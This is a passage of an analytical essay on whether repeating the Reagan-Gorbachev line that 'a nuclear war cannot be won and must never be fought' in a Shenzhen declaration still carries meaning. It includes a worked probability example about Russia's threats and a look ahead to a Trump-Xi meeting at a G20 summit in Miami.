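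The extra clauses also make the declaration harder for others to adopt. Britain, France and Germany all belong to the International Criminal Court and are very unlikely to endorse a warning against it just to support a sentence about nuclear war. The five-power statement was easier to welcome because almost everything in it concerned nuclear weapons.

A sentence can still be useful when the clauses around it cover other subjects, though. Reagan and Gorbachev's joint statement also covered many subjects, including humanitarian cases, that few people remember now. Governments and campaigners quoted the sentence they wanted by itself. They can do the same with the Shenzhen text, and more easily, because the sentence was already famous. The other clauses therefore probably weaken the declaration as evidence of what the three leaders believe, but do little to make the sentence less quotable.

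### Does repetition wear it out?

Repeating an old sentence can renew common knowledge of it. The officials who read the Geneva statement in 1985 have retired, and a young officer in 2015 might never have heard of the sentence. Repetition also makes the sentence a better focal point. Someone guessing which principle a rival government will accept in a crisis can reasonably choose the one its leaders have signed several times.

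People learn less from a statement they expected to hear. Putin's record further reduces what they learn from the sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." He signed it in January 2022, threatened nuclear use that same year, and let his Foreign Ministry reaffirm it between threats.

Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to make nuclear threats or not. At first she expects governments that don't make threats to repeat the sentence 90% of the time, and governments that do to repeat it 45% of the time. Hearing it raises her confidence that the government won't make threats from 50% to about 67% (0.9 / 1.35). Then she watches Russia make threats and reaffirm the sentence in the same year, and decides that governments that make threats repeat it 85% of the time. Hearing it now raises her confidence from 50% to only about 51% (0.9 / 1.75).

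As repeating the sentence becomes routine, leaving it out becomes more informative, like the refusals before 2022. If the three leaders meet again and drop it, diplomats will ask why, which gives the leaders some reason to keep it even when nobody learns much from hearing it.

The sentence has thus become less useful as evidence of intentions, but governments more firmly expect one another to accept it as a standard. That expectation probably matters more for a sentence that binds nobody, since other governments could quote it to Moscow in 2022 no matter how little they trusted Putin. The greater risk is that leaders use it as a substitute for harder steps. In 1985 it accompanied negotiations on deep cuts, whereas in Shenzhen it came with an undated promise to talk, at a time when no limits on American and Russian long-range weapons were in force.

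### Plans for Miami

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their main unfinished business was trade, including lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of their tariff truce. A broader text on AI looked unlikely at the summit because Washington had asked the G20 to stay out of governing the technology. A joint sentence on military AI from Trump and Xi alone would not have conflicted with that request, and would have settled whether Xi accepted Bessent's account.
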